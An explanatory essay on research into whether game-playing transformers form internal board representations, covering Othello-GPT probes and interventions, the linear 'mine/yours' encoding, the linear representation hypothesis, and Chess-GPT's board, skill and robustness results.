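# Othello-GPT after Kenneth Li: linear probes, Chess-GPT and the dispute over world models

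## The original Othello experiment and what Kenneth Li claimed

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, then searched its internal activity for a representation of the board and reported finding one. Li's team used "world model" to mean an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that this study and its first follow-up are perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models.

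The experiment bears on a dispute about what language models learn from being trained to predict the next word of a text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that the text these models produce is not grounded in "any model of the world", and that they are only "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words according to how words tend to combine. The opposing view is that learning to predict well can lead a network to represent the things the text is about. This is hard to settle with ordinary language, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a sentence and check a network against it. In a board game, the state is what stands on each square, and a short program can compute it exactly from the moves. In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess moves and found that the predictions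 looked as if the models tracked the board, but they did not examine what form the tracking took inside the network, which Li's team later did in Othello, a simpler game.

### Why the board is hard to read off the moves

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means enclosing an unbroken straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. The line can be a row, column or diagonal. The player must then flip every outflanked disc, in all directions, to their own colour. A player who cannot outflank anything passes. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

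Suppose a game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and opens with the moves E3, D3, C4. Black's move to E3 flips E4. White's move to D3 traps the black disc on D4 between D3 and D5, so D4 turns white. Black's move to C4 traps D4 between C4 and E4, so D4 turns black again. D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although neither player has placed a disc there. Later in a game, a single move can flip discs up to six squares away.

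A list of moves makes it easy to tell which squares have discs but hard to tell what colour the discs are. The list Othello-GPT receives gives only the square for each move, not who made it.

### The network and its training

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its vocabulary consists of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, where nobody ever plays. The network turns each move into a vector of 512 numbers and passes it through eight layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes weighted sums of the vector, computes something from them, and adds the result back in. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier moves. After the last layer, weighted sums of the vector at the latest move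 give each of the 60 squares a score as the next move.

The network has about 25 million parameters, which start at random values, so it begins with no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours or that there is a board.

Li's team trained one model, the synthetic model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained another, the championship model, on games between human players, 7,605 from one website and 132,921 from another. They kept a fifth of these human games for validation. They then gave each model games it had not seen and checked whether its top prediction for each move was legal. The synthetic model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, the championship model's in 5.17%, and an untrained model's in 93.29%. The championship model's higher error rate left it unclear how well a network can learn the board from human games, which partly motivated Adam Karvonen's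 later work on chess.

To test whether the synthetic model had simply memorised games, Li's team built a new training set of 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02%. Recall of whole games cannot explain that result, because the test sequences had not occurred in training. Different move orders can lead to the same position, as the team pointed out, so some of the test positions may have occurred in training. Legal predictions alone also reveal little about how a network arrives at them.

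### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The network stays fixed while the probe trains. Li's team trained probes on the 512 activations after a given layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. If a probe is accurate on positions it did not train on, the activations contain that information in some form.

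They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*). It takes three weighted sums of the activation vector *x*, one each for black, white and empty, and converts them into probabilities. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)). It first computes a set of intermediate sums and replaces the negative ones with zero, then takes the final weighted sums. The extra step lets the probe detect combinations such as "one of these two things but not both", which no single weighted sum can.

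The table gives the lowest error rate Li and colleagues obtained at any layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship model | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic model | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network barely helped the linear probes. It helped the nonlinear probes much more, at least with the model trained on synthetic games, where their error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth. The network seems to compute the board state gradually across its layers.

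The untrained network is a control. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a sufficiently powerful probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, in which case its accuracy would reflect the probe's own computation. Even a random network preserves some trace of the moves. But on the untrained network the nonlinear probes did hardly better than the linear ones, so a single hidden layer is evidently not enough to reconstruct an Othello game from those traces. Training must have added something the probes could detect.

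### Changing the board in mid-computation

A network's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Li's team tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board information by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the predicted moves changed accordingly.

Say the probe reads E6 as white and the experimenters want it black. In ordinary probe training the activations stay fixed while the probe's weights change. The intervention swaps these roles, keeping the probe fixed and nudging the activation vector in small steps until the probe reads the board they want:

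*x*′ ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *B*′ is the desired board, *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, *L* measures how far that output is from *B*′, and α sets the size of the step.

An edit at a single layer does not last, because later layers keep drawing on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the next layer flipped the edited disc back. The team therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point to the end, each time on the activation for the latest move. Starting at layer 4 worked best. In earlier layers the board representation is not yet reliable enough to edit, and starting later leaves too few layers to compute new moves from the edited board.

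The test used 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For each, the team took as many of the network's top-ranked squares as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the legal moves missing from that set plus the illegal ones in it. Without intervention, the average error was 2.68 on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With it, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. An illegal move takes the place of each missing legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means the set was entirely correct in at least 94% of cases.

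I think the unreachable boards are the more telling half of this.

No sequence of legal moves leads to these positions, so the network cannot be completing a game that resembles one from its training. Nanda was wary of the method because gradient descent can push activations far from anything the network normally produces. He still considered the result very strong evidence that the representation is causally linked to the predictions, since the network had to compute which moves were legal on the altered board.

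Li's team used the same technique to find which squares matter to a prediction, changing the squares one at a time and recording how far the probability of a given move fell. In the synthetic model, the squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal, which are the discs it would flip and the disc at the far end of the line. In the championship model many other squares mattered too, as one might expect from games in which people were trying to win. The method can miss squares that matter when a move captures along several lines, because breaking one line leaves the move legal and its probability may hardly change.

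### Four claims of different strength

The paper's argument contains four claims, and the later work bears on them differently:

- Othello-GPT represents the state of the board. The evidence is the accuracy of the nonlinear probes, together with their failure on an untrained network.
- It uses this representation to predict moves. The evidence is the interventions.
- The representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". The evidence is the gap between the two kinds of probe.
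- Training on sequences can therefore produce more than "surface statistics", by which Li's team meant a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process generating the data.

The claim that the model uses its board representation has the most direct experimental support. The claim that this representation is nonlinear has the least, because it rests on the failure of linear probes at one task, sorting squares into black, white and empty. How well the experiment supports the claim about surface statistics depends on how far one generalizes from a game to language.

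Li made the case to a wider audience in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), an article in the online magazine The Gradient. Li asks the reader to imagine a crow outside a window that cannot see the board but hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and begins to call out legal moves too. One of the friends finds birdseed on the windowsill arranged in the pattern of the current game. When somebody rearranges the seeds, the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The seeds stand for what the probes detected, and rearranging them stands for the intervention. Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, but declines to say whether it "understands" anything.

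In the Gradient article, Li also acknowledges that the setting was favourable. The researchers knew the rules and the form of the board beforehand, so they knew what to probe for. Together with whose turn it is, the board also captures everything in the move list needed to predict a legal move. For a real language model, Li writes, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model that might lie behind the text.

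### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim about nonlinearity conflicted with a working assumption of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A month before Li's paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had set out this assumption as the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks represent features, meaning properties of the input such as the gender of a word, as directions in activation space. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂, …, and their directions are *W*₁, *W*₂, …, then the activation vector is *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …. The features can be complicated functions of the input, but the step from features to activations has to be linear.

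The main reason to expect linear representations is that a transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications. A later layer can recover a property stored as a direction with one weighted sum, whereas a nonlinear code takes extra layers to decode. Researchers still rely on the idea, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) separate several versions, including that adding a fixed vector changes a concept, that a weighted sum can recover a property, and that activations are sums of feature directions. Kenneth Li's linear probes tested the second version, and it failed when the property was whether a square was black, white or empty.

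The result was troubling because the interventions indicated that the network did have a good representation of the board and used it. Without them, the result might have meant only that the network had no such representation. Nanda saw two possible explanations. Either Othello-GPT had a fundamentally nonlinear representation that its later layers could use directly, or it had a linear representation of simpler features, from which the nonlinear probe was computing the colours. Comparing it with an untrained network cannot show which is right, since an untrained network would lack the simpler features too. Nanda wrote that the first possibility "would be a big deal if true", and it would have made him notably more pessimistic about reverse-engineering networks at all.

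By Nanda's account, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, predicted that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. But Martin Wattenberg, who had co-authored both that paper and Li's, thought the representation itself was nonlinear. *Toy Models of Superposition* had warned that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". Li's team had taken the features to be black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later showed that linear probes succeed when they instead classify discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

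## Neel Nanda's finding that the board is encoded linearly

In March 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, published the results of about 20 hours of work on Li's synthetic model. He found that the network encodes the board linearly, representing each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This linear encoding showed that Olah's prediction was correct for this network and Wattenberg's was not.

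### A neuron whose colours reversed

Nanda started with activation patching, a way to find which parts of a network matter to a particular prediction. The experimenter runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, which turned one square, C0 in his numbering, from a legal next move into an illegal one. He copied neuron activations one at a time from the original run into the altered one. Copying the activation of neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of the score that C0 had lost.

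He ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 30 positions where this neuron was most active. In some of them D1 was white and E2 was black, and in others the reverse, depending on whose turn it was. In all of them, D1 held an opposing disc and E2 held one of the mover's own. C0, D1 and E2 are neighbours on a diagonal, so the mover could outflank D1 by playing C0. The neuron seems to detect one of the ways in which C0 can be legal, for either player.

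Nanda wrote in his notes at the time, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He skipped his usual checks on other neurons and trained two linear probes, one on positions with Black to move and one on positions with White to move. Each distinguished black from white nearly perfectly. Their directions were nearly the negatives of each other, so a direction that represents "black" on Black's turn represents "white" on White's turn, and is most simply described as "mine", from the perspective of the player to move.

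### Why Li's linear probes failed

The four combinations of player to move and disc colour are enough to show the problem. Let *p* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. The "mine" signal is their product, *m* = *pc*.

| Player to move (*p*) | Disc (*c*) | "Mine" signal (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | black (+1) | +1 |
| Black (+1) | white (−1) | −1 |
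| White (−1) | black (+1) | −1 |
| White (−1) | white (−1) | +1 |

The signal for black discs is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and the reverse for white discs. Both average zero across the two players' turns, so a probe for colour cannot use this direction to distinguish black discs from white ones.

Giving the probe the turn as well doesn't help. If it computes *ap* + *bm* with any weights *a* and *b*, the two black cases give *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, and the two white cases give *a* − *b* and −*a* + *b*. Each pair averages zero, so no cut-off can separate the black values from the white ones. Computer scientists call this pattern exclusive or (XOR).

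A probe with one hidden layer can compute the colour from *p* and *m* using two hidden units, ReLU(*p* + *m*) and ReLU(−*p* − *m*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a black disc, *p* and *m* are equal, so one unit gives 2 and the other 0. For a white disc, they have opposite signs, so both units give 0. The units therefore sum to 2 for black and 0 for white. Nanda speculated that Li's nonlinear probes had learned something like this. If so, the network computed whose disc was on each square, and the probe converted that into a colour.

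### Testing the encoding properly

Nanda and colleagues turned the weekend project into a systematic experiment, most of which Andrew Lee ran. They trained a linear probe at each layer on 3.5 million games to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, and tested the probes on 1,000 other games. The best layer's probe was 99.6% accurate. When the labels were black, white and empty instead, linear probes never got above 75.0%, and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%, slightly less than the best linear probe with the first set of labels. Always guessing the most likely state for each square at that point in the game gave 61.8%.

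Editing the board became simpler too. In place of Li's repeated gradient steps, the new method adds a single vector at each layer:

*x*′ ← *x* + α*v*

Here *x* is the residual stream, *v* is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets the size of the edit. On 1,000 test positions in which the edit changed a disc's owner, the network's top-ranked moves contained 0.10 errors on average, against 0.12 with Li's method and 2.72 with no edit. The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to mean much. Plain addition does as well as gradient descent, and this matters because the success of such a simple edit is much less likely to come from the editing method itself. Nanda's team also used the "empty" direction to erase discs, which Li's team had not tried.

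As with Li's method, the edit must be made at enough layers to work. Nanda and colleagues suggest one reason may be that the network partly repairs itself after an edit, as other researchers had seen in language models.

A linear encoding also makes it easier to trace where information comes from. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of the network's components, so any weighted sum of its entries splits into a contribution from each component. Nanda's team did this for empty squares. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and attention heads in the first layer, which copy information from earlier moves, pass on which squares have been played. Their output for a played square points roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Accuracy at telling empty squares from filled ones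 rises from 76.8% before that attention step to 98.9% after it.

Some attention heads attend only to earlier moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone labelled the data for a probe.

Lee also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move has just flipped. A linear probe for this reached an F1 score of 97 out of 100 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms). Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc cut the average error, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped, from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this information as well. This was unexpected because the flips are needed for updating the board move by move, and an eight-layer transformer can't carry out some 60 updates in a row. Nanda and colleagues treat the finding as a clue to how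 the network computes the board, which they did not work out.

### Nanda's own caveats

Nanda was confident in the probes but less confident in the edits he had made that weekend. He had tried the edits in only a handful of case studies, and some worked only after he adjusted their strength or moved them to another layer. The later benchmark of 1,000 positions addresses the concern about relying on case studies. The probes' task was also slightly easier than in Li's work, because Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game.

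Nanda's larger caveat was that his result showed little about how often large language models form world models in practice. He thought it slightly strengthened Li's evidence that a network trained only to predict the next token can form one, which he already believed. Othello-GPT has only legal moves to predict, so it has room to use 128 of the 512 numbers in its residual stream for the board, by his rough count two for each square. A language model has far more to predict and relatively less room, so an approximation that uses less capacity may often serve it better. Nanda guessed that language models do sometimes build world models, when the gain in prediction justifies the capacity they take up. He wanted people to settle this by studying language models directly.

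### How far a probe can get without any flips

A high probe score can be less impressive than it looks if the answer is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the Othello result this could explain, using a baseline that doesn't use the network's activations. For each square, the baseline receives whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how many moves ago. It doesn't compute flips, so it has the board as it would look if discs kept their original colour. It classifies 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, and 81% as mine, theirs or empty.

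The question is then how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

share recovered = (probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A baseline restricted to linear classifiers scores 0.803 on mine, theirs and empty, and the linear probe on the network scores 0.986. A perfect score is 1, so the probe closes (0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.183 / 0.197, or about 93%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Against the stronger baseline of 0.81, the figure is 92%. The activations therefore encode nearly everything that requires knowing about flips in linear form.

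The linear probe for black, white and empty scores only 0.74, below the baseline of 0.80. This fits the four cases above fairly well. In Garg's test positions, 46% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73, almost exactly the real probe's score. When Garg gave linear probes the activations as well as the baseline's information, the activations added nothing for black and white (a change of −0.001) but added 18 percentage points for mine and theirs.

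Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered just 45% of the gap. I don't think this undermines Li's original finding, because of the training data.

 

Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than Li's team used, and describes the accuracies as lower bounds. Li's nonlinear probes were 98.3% accurate, which by the same formula would recover about nine tenths of the gap. A baseline with a rough rule for guessing flips would also score higher than Garg's and leave a smaller gap for any probe to recover. The comparison does not affect the evidence from the interventions.

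### Evidence for and against the linear representation hypothesis

Nanda called his result "moderate evidence" for the hypothesis. It is stronger evidence than another example of a linear feature would be, because Li's paper had looked like a counterexample and the hypothesis correctly predicted that simpler linear features lay underneath. The evidence is still limited to one successful prediction about one small network.

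Whether the board is encoded linearly depends on what one counts as a feature. Othello-GPT still encodes black and white nonlinearly, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict Li's. Their paper includes an analogy from Wattenberg, in which a network that computes gravity has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

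If researchers can always redefine the feature until the encoding comes out linear, the hypothesis can't fail. In Othello, the choice of "mine" over "black" has independent support, more than most features in a language model have. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of own and opposing discs, some attention heads separate the two players' moves, and adding the "mine" direction changes the predicted moves as it should.

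The Othello result seems to hold beyond Li's original network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full synthetic data. A linear map could also bring different models' activations into close agreement, but the team tested this on models trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic games. They did not test mine/theirs probes, so the study provides little evidence about whether the board is encoded linearly. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this more directly in *MetaOthello*. They trained transformers on Othello and on variants with different rules, such as one that removes outflanked discs instead of flipping them, and linear probes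 for mine, yours and empty worked in every game. In networks trained on two games at once, a probe from one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. When the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, the two sets of probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but a rotation raised it to 0.98. However, all of these networks had the same architecture, and the team used only linear probes, which can't rule out additional nonlinear structure.

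Other language models provide known exceptions, at least to the stricter versions of the hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles, in calendar order. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, and neither means much without the other. The team tested this by checking whether any rotation could split the feature into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. This contradicts the idea that every feature is a single direction. But the circle lies in a flat plane within the activation space, and weighted sums of the activations give both coordinates, so Engels and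 colleagues agree that it is linear in the broader sense.

Their circle of days may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels's team had found that words like "early" and "late" shift a day's position towards its neighbours, which suggested that the space between two days might represent the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore had a direction nearly at right angles to the circle, much as one would expect from the linear hypothesis. The seven days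 still need a plane, and since there are only seven, the result may not carry over to something that varies continuously, like colour.

The clearest counterexample comes from a different kind of network, the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks, with states of 48 or 64 numbers, stored each token at a different order of magnitude, depending on its position in the sequence. The tokens are layered like an onion, and any direction through the state cuts across several layers. Trying to swap tokens by editing a separate linear subspace for each position worked 0% of the time in these small networks, while edits that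 took the magnitudes into account worked 83% to 87% of the time.

This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks encode everything linearly, but not the weaker claim that they often do. In the same experiment, networks with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers gave each position in the sequence its own linear subspace, and the linear edits worked every time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use separate subspaces when they have enough space for the task. Othello-GPT probably had enough, since Nanda suspected that it was considerably larger than the game required. A much narrower network trained on the same games would be a harder test of whether the board stays linear.

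## Adam Karvonen's test in chess with human games

In Othello, board probes had worked well only on the model trained on synthetic games, so networks may learn to track a board accurately only from millions of randomly generated games. That would limit what we could infer from the result about language models. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, points out in the post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that nobody can generate computer code by sampling uniformly from all possible programs.

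Karvonen suspected a simpler cause, a shortage of human games. Billions of human chess games are available online. For the paper *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen took 16 million from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the championship model's data set.

### Learning chess from text

Chess-GPT reads games in standard written notation, one character at a time. The text "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" means that White moved a pawn to e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and White moved a knight to f3. The notation doesn't list where the pieces stand, and it usually leaves out the square a piece came from. Karvonen trained two transformers to predict the next character, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, like Othello-GPT, and one with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both use a vocabulary of 32 characters.

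The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%, far better than the championship model's rate in Othello. Against level 0 of the chess engine Stockfish, rated about 1300 Elo, they scored 46% and 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Karvonen also compared 100 of the games with the training data. By the tenth turn, or 20 single moves, none of them still matched a game in the data, so recall of whole games can't explain the legal moves here either.

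This fits Karvonen's explanation but doesn't establish it, because the game had changed along with the amount of data. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, provide a better comparison. They trained larger chess transformers, with 86 million parameters, on human and random games in different amounts. These are the results for ordinary next-token training, with each network tested on unseen games of the kind it had trained on:

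| Training games | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% |
| 500,000 human | 96.40% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% |

This measure depends heavily on the number of games and hardly at all on their origin. The smaller of the two human collections consists of stronger games, but if anything that should have helped it.

### From single squares to whole boards

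Karvonen then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the six types of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possible states. One set of probes read the activations just before White's moves and another just before Black's. Karvonen trained each set on 10,000 games that Chess-GPT had not seen and tested it on 10,000 more. The best probes on the larger network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network of the same size. When a single set of probes labelled pieces as white or black on every move, accuracy was only 86%, so the mine/theirs encoding seems to carry over to chess.

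Many squares are empty, which makes a high average easier to reach, but the probes also did well on the pieces. For the larger network, the F1 score for every type of piece was between 0.983 and 0.998, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for the untrained network. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) also found that leaving out empty squares and pieces still in their starting places lowered a chess probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

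Accuracy per square can still make accuracy per board look higher than it is. Karvonen's first post reported 99.2% of squares correct, and a reader replied that this could mean only half of all positions were entirely right. An error rate of 0.8% over 64 squares averages 0.51 errors per board. If no board had more than one error, 51% of boards would contain a mistake.

The 99.2% came from a network trained on games played by Stockfish. In the same post, the larger network trained on human games scored 98.6%, or 0.90 errors per board, which guarantees only that about 10% of boards were correct. The paper's figure of 99.6% is much better:

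64 × 0.004 = 0.256 errors per board

If the probe reads 99.6% of squares correctly, at least 74% of boards must be entirely correct. If errors were independent across squares, the share would be 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%. It would be higher if errors clustered, as they might when a probe misses a move and gets both the old and the new square wrong. With two errors on every faulty board, 87% of boards would be correct. For the smaller network, at 99.1% per square, the minimum is 42%. These figures describe the probe's readings, and errors can come from either the probe or the network.

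The probes also show at which layers the board can be read. Accuracy peaks at layer 6 in the smaller network but doesn't reach a similar level until layer 12 in the larger one. Karvonen had expected a network to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. The probes can't show how the network computes the board. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025), Mei proposed an algorithm by which a transformer trained on written chess games does so.

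### Erasing a piece

To test whether Chess-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, Karvonen deleted pieces from its activations. If the network's top move is a pawn from c2 to c3, for example, he subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, leaves the text of the game unchanged, and samples five moves. The edit succeeds if the moves are legal on a board without that pawn. The test is demanding because he deletes the piece the network was about to move, whereas deleting an irrelevant piece would leave most of its moves legal anyway.

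Across 5,000 positions, the larger network's moves were legal on the altered board 40.5% of the time without the edit and 92.0% with it. For the smaller network, the share rose from 41.0% to 90.4%.

The edit appears to change what the network computes about other pieces' moves. If it only made the network less likely to move the removed piece, the network's remaining moves would mostly be legal with or without that piece. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, 6.6 percentage points fewer than on the altered one. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only because the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the square it had occupied.

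The edits are crude, and erasing the c2 pawn also made the probes' readings of the other pawns less distinct. The share of legal moves reached about 98% when Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each position and kept one that worked, but this is an upper bound because he chose the strength after seeing the result. In a second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the failures come from the editing method or from a poor representation of the board.

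Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated this kind of edit on a 12-layer network trained on about 94 million Lichess games from one month. On average, the network gave 41% of its probability to legal continuations on the altered board without an edit, and 88% after an edit along a linear probe's direction. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depends on the edit's direction, not just its size.

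Davis and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hope these features will match concepts nobody thought to probe for. Edits based on them scored about 41%, practically the same as making no edit. Davis and colleagues think this is because an autoencoder learns whatever features best reconstruct the activations, and these need not correspond to pieces and squares.

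One of their examples addresses the objection about discouraged moves more directly. After the moves e4 and d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing the pawn on d5. The team edited only Black's pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5, so that the e4 pawn was blocked and had nothing to capture. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. This is a single case, but the edit didn't change the e4 pawn itself, only the pawns around it.

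A random vector may be too easy a comparison, though. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports a test on a different, 270-million-parameter chess transformer. A linear probe could detect whether a piece was pinned, meaning it could not move without exposing its king, and pushing activations along the probe's direction changed the network's evaluation of positions. But pushing with the same strength along the direction for a broader concept, a king lined up with an attacking piece, changed the evaluation more, although the two directions were nearly at right angles. The network's recommended move rarely changed. A comparable control for Chess-GPT would be subtracting the direction for a pawn on a neighbouring square and checking that moves from c2 do not change.

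### Player skill

Players in human games differ in ability, unlike in random games, so estimating their skill should help predict the next move. Karvonen trained linear probes on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. An earlier attempt to predict the exact rating was less informative. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most of the players had similar ratings.

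Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a skill vector. Adding this vector should improve the network's play, and subtracting it should worsen it. The table gives win rates against Stockfish level 0, each over 5,000 games. Half the tests began from the normal starting position and half after 20 random moves.

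| Network and starting board | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, randomised | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, randomised | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Karvonen argues that Chess-GPT's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7% on randomised boards because the network predicts how the game would continue, and a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players. The drop could also mean that Chess-GPT had learned only superficial patterns. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the randomised games as low-skill, but this is modest evidence for Karvonen's explanation, since the probe had only two answers to choose from and had trained on ordinary games. The stronger evidence is that adding the skill vector raised the win rate to 43.2%, recovering half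 of the loss, even though the vector came from normal human games. It is not known whether a better edit could recover the other half.

Adding the vector could do little to improve play on normal boards. The average rating in the training data was 1,690, which Karvonen puts above the network's own ability, so the network was probably already playing about as well as it could. The large drop in performance from subtracting the vector is weaker evidence on its own, since almost any damage to the network makes it play worse, although Karvonen checked that over 98% of moves stayed legal.

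### Searching for sequences that cause illegal moves

An average over ordinary games can hide rare failures. Balogh and Jelasity looked for them on purpose. They call a network sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence that leaves a move to play, so a single counterexample is enough to refute soundness. Their search program plays White, always legally, and the network replies as Black. In its most effective form, it chooses White's move *a* by looking one move ahead:

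*a*\* = argmax over legal *a* of [max over illegal *b* of *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the game so far and *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*) is the probability the network assigns to the reply *b* after White plays *a*. White picks the move that makes some illegal reply as likely as possible.

Balogh and Jelasity found that none of their 24 networks was sound. One, trained on Karvonen's Lichess games, made legal moves 99.85% of the time in ordinary games. The search made it fail in about 39% of games that started from openings in the training data, and in 67%, 79% and 86% of games that started from random openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves. A failure can also be a wrong prediction that the game is over, which is a natural mistake after training on games that often end in resignation. But they found that illegal moves made up most of the failures for nearly all networks.

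Karvonen's explanation for poor play on randomised boards, that the network imitates weak players, doesn't account for its illegal moves. Even weak players' games on Lichess contain only legal moves, so imitating them should produce bad moves but not illegal ones.

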